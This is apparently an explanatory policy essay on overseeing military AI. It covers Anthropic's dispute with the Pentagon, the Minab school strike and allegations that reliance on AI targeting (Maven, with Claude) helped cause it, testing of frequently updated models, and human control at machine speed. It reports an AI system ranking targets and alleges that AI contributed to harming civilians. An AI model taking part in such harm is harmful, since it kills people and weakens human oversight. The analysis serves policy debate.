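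Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way because of concerns that the military could use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Supporters of such limits can also argue that a company is normally free to choose what it sells, and that the law changes more slowly than AI, so a use may be lawful only because legislators have not yet considered it. The developer may also know about failures that its customer has not seen.

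The government's argument is strongest against restrictions that a company hides or adds after troops have come to depend on its product. It is weaker against conditions stated before signing, since the department can then buy from someone else. The company's argument is most persuasive on reliability, because tests can show whether a model is ready to control a weapon. It is less persuasive on how much surveillance a democracy should allow, because executives have no special authority to answer that question.

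Anthropic's two conditions also allowed much of what worries critics of military AI. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), Claude was running inside the Maven Smart System during the Iran war and helped generate and rank targets. If people approved each target, that use was not a fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon lost a supplier over the dispute, but it is not known to have redesigned, delayed or canceled a weapon as a result.

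### The investigation into the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

Strong evidence indicates that American forces hit the school. An AP reconstruction (2026) found that at least one US missile struck it, and Reuters reported within a week that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. As of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. In September, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission concluded that the school building was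 the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The White House rejected the report.

A force can target a school without knowing that it is one. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes what officials told Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon investigation. By their account, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed a playground, sports markings and walls separating the school from the compound. Some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody put them into the main targeting database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

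The role of AI is less certain than the origin of the missile:

| Claim about AI | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Maven helped select targets in the Iran campaign | Senior US officials | Established |
| Heavy reliance on AI contributed to the strike | Officials' accounts of the Pentagon investigation | Alleged, since the findings are unpublished |
| Maven recommended the school site as a target | Bloomberg's reporting | Alleged |
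| A person made the final decision | The belief of David Petraeus, a retired general | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| The strike would not have happened without AI | No public evidence | Not established |

The third and fourth claims appear in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and both could be true. A person might have approved a recommendation that the software drew from an old record. The old record could also have led to the same attack without any AI. To find out which happened, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, whether anyone opened a recent image of the site, and how long any person approving the strike had to decide.

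The military has been slow to answer such questions in public. In March it opened an independent investigation into the Iran school strike and interviewed service members involved, but it delayed a related intelligence review (CNN, in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In June senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings (ABC News, 2026, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*). In July more than two dozen senators demanded that the administration disclose the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

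The strike led US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, to tighten its targeting procedures and expand its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second AI tool might have spotted the playground in new satellite images, but it would probably have confirmed the mistake if it had consulted the same outdated database. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of check the command has added, or whether it addresses the failures the investigators found.

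### What advanced models make harder

Each of these mechanisms works best on a product that changes slowly and has a clear purpose. That description fits tanks and missiles fairly well, but not commercial AI models.

Hegseth's 30-day target for new models leaves testers and lawyers little time. If a supplier updates its model every month, the version tested in a six-month trial will be six updates behind by the end. The lawyers' finding may no longer hold either, because an update that improves a model's average accuracy can make it worse at recognizing a particular kind of building. Testers could rerun a fixed set of difficult cases after each update, but they would also need enough staff to write new ones. Congress normally passes one defense bill a year, so legislators would do better to require such tests than to regulate a particular model.

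The law on operational testing is also written for weapons that move from small production runs to full-rate production. A model that the Pentagon rents as a service never reaches that stage. Unless Congress or the Pentagon creates another checkpoint, millions of people could be using the model before the testing office has a legal opportunity to object.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Companies usually keep them secret. Reviewers can still test the model by studying its answers to inputs, but they may not be able to keep a copy of the exact version or look for hidden behavior inside it. Investigators cannot reliably repeat a recommendation from February if the supplier has since retired the model that made it. The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude also comes partly from this secrecy, because a customer that could inspect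 and freeze a model would have less reason to worry about changes.

Lawyers judge a weapon by its expected use, but staff may use the same general-purpose AI model to summarize reports and to rank targets. The model wasn't designed as a weapon, and software that only recommends targets may not count as one under a state's review rules. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap because it deals with autonomy in weapons. The people who buy a model for office work may therefore never ask for a legal review, and the officers who later connect it to targeting data may assume that someone else already has. Reviewing each new military use would close this gap but require many more reviews.

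Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Summers compares AI targeting with automated air defenses, which already fire without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. Software that gathers intelligence and proposes targets has a much wider task, and it can reach a conclusion before anyone understands the basis for it.

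Speed can also leave too little time for decisions that the law does not settle. In British targeting practice, as Summers describes it, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully attack a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. An attack on an enemy commander in a crowded district might be lawful but turn local people against the coalition or divide its members. A weapons review cannot settle years in advance whether forces should make such an attack, and a tester can measure only whether the advisers have time to consider it.

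Summers concludes that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight and also target at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now which judgments must remain human, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to find targets. The Senate committee's proposed records of target selection would help improve oversight, provided they cover every tool that influenced a decision. The British panel was concerned about this coverage in December 2025.

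### The case against binding powers

Binding checks can add to the delays that already put soldiers at risk when an enemy adapts quickly. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon was slow to buy innovative technology and to learn from modern battlefields. The committee stressed weak industrial capacity and the need for steady funding, and did not blame independent reviewers. Removing those reviewers would leave both problems in place.

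The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, more than four years later than planned, largely because the simulator for its required final operational tests was not ready. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 of the aircraft under the rules for low-rate production. The testing requirement delayed the official decision without keeping the fighter out of service, so it had some of the drawbacks of a strict check but gave less protection.

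Secrecy also makes a reviewer with a veto hard to hold accountable. The reviewer needs access to classified designs, test results and intelligence, and usually cannot explain a refusal in public. Citizens would have to trust the reviewer much as they now have to trust the ministry, because nobody outside would know if the reviewer blocked a good weapon out of excessive caution or approved a bad one under pressure. Reporting secretly to a legislative committee, as the testing office can, reduces this problem if the legislators take an interest.

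Opponents can also question a reviewer's right to overrule an elected government. Congress has the strongest claim to that right because voters choose its members. The testing director's authority comes from a law and a Senate vote, and government lawyers apply rules that their state has accepted. A company has no such mandate, and an expert board of the kind Taddeo proposed would have one only if a government or parliament granted it. Even then, board members might use a power meant for unsafe systems to impose their own views on war. A narrow legal standard, such as whether an operator can stop an attack in time, would limit that risk better than a general power to reject unethical weapons.

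Officials have more reason to weaken a body that can obstruct them than one they can ignore. The Californian judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. Hegseth said he was halving the testing office to save money, and there is no proof that a particular test report provoked him. But he could make the cut without asking Congress to change the director's powers. A legal right to refuse gives reviewers much less power if they cannot protect their staff and budget.
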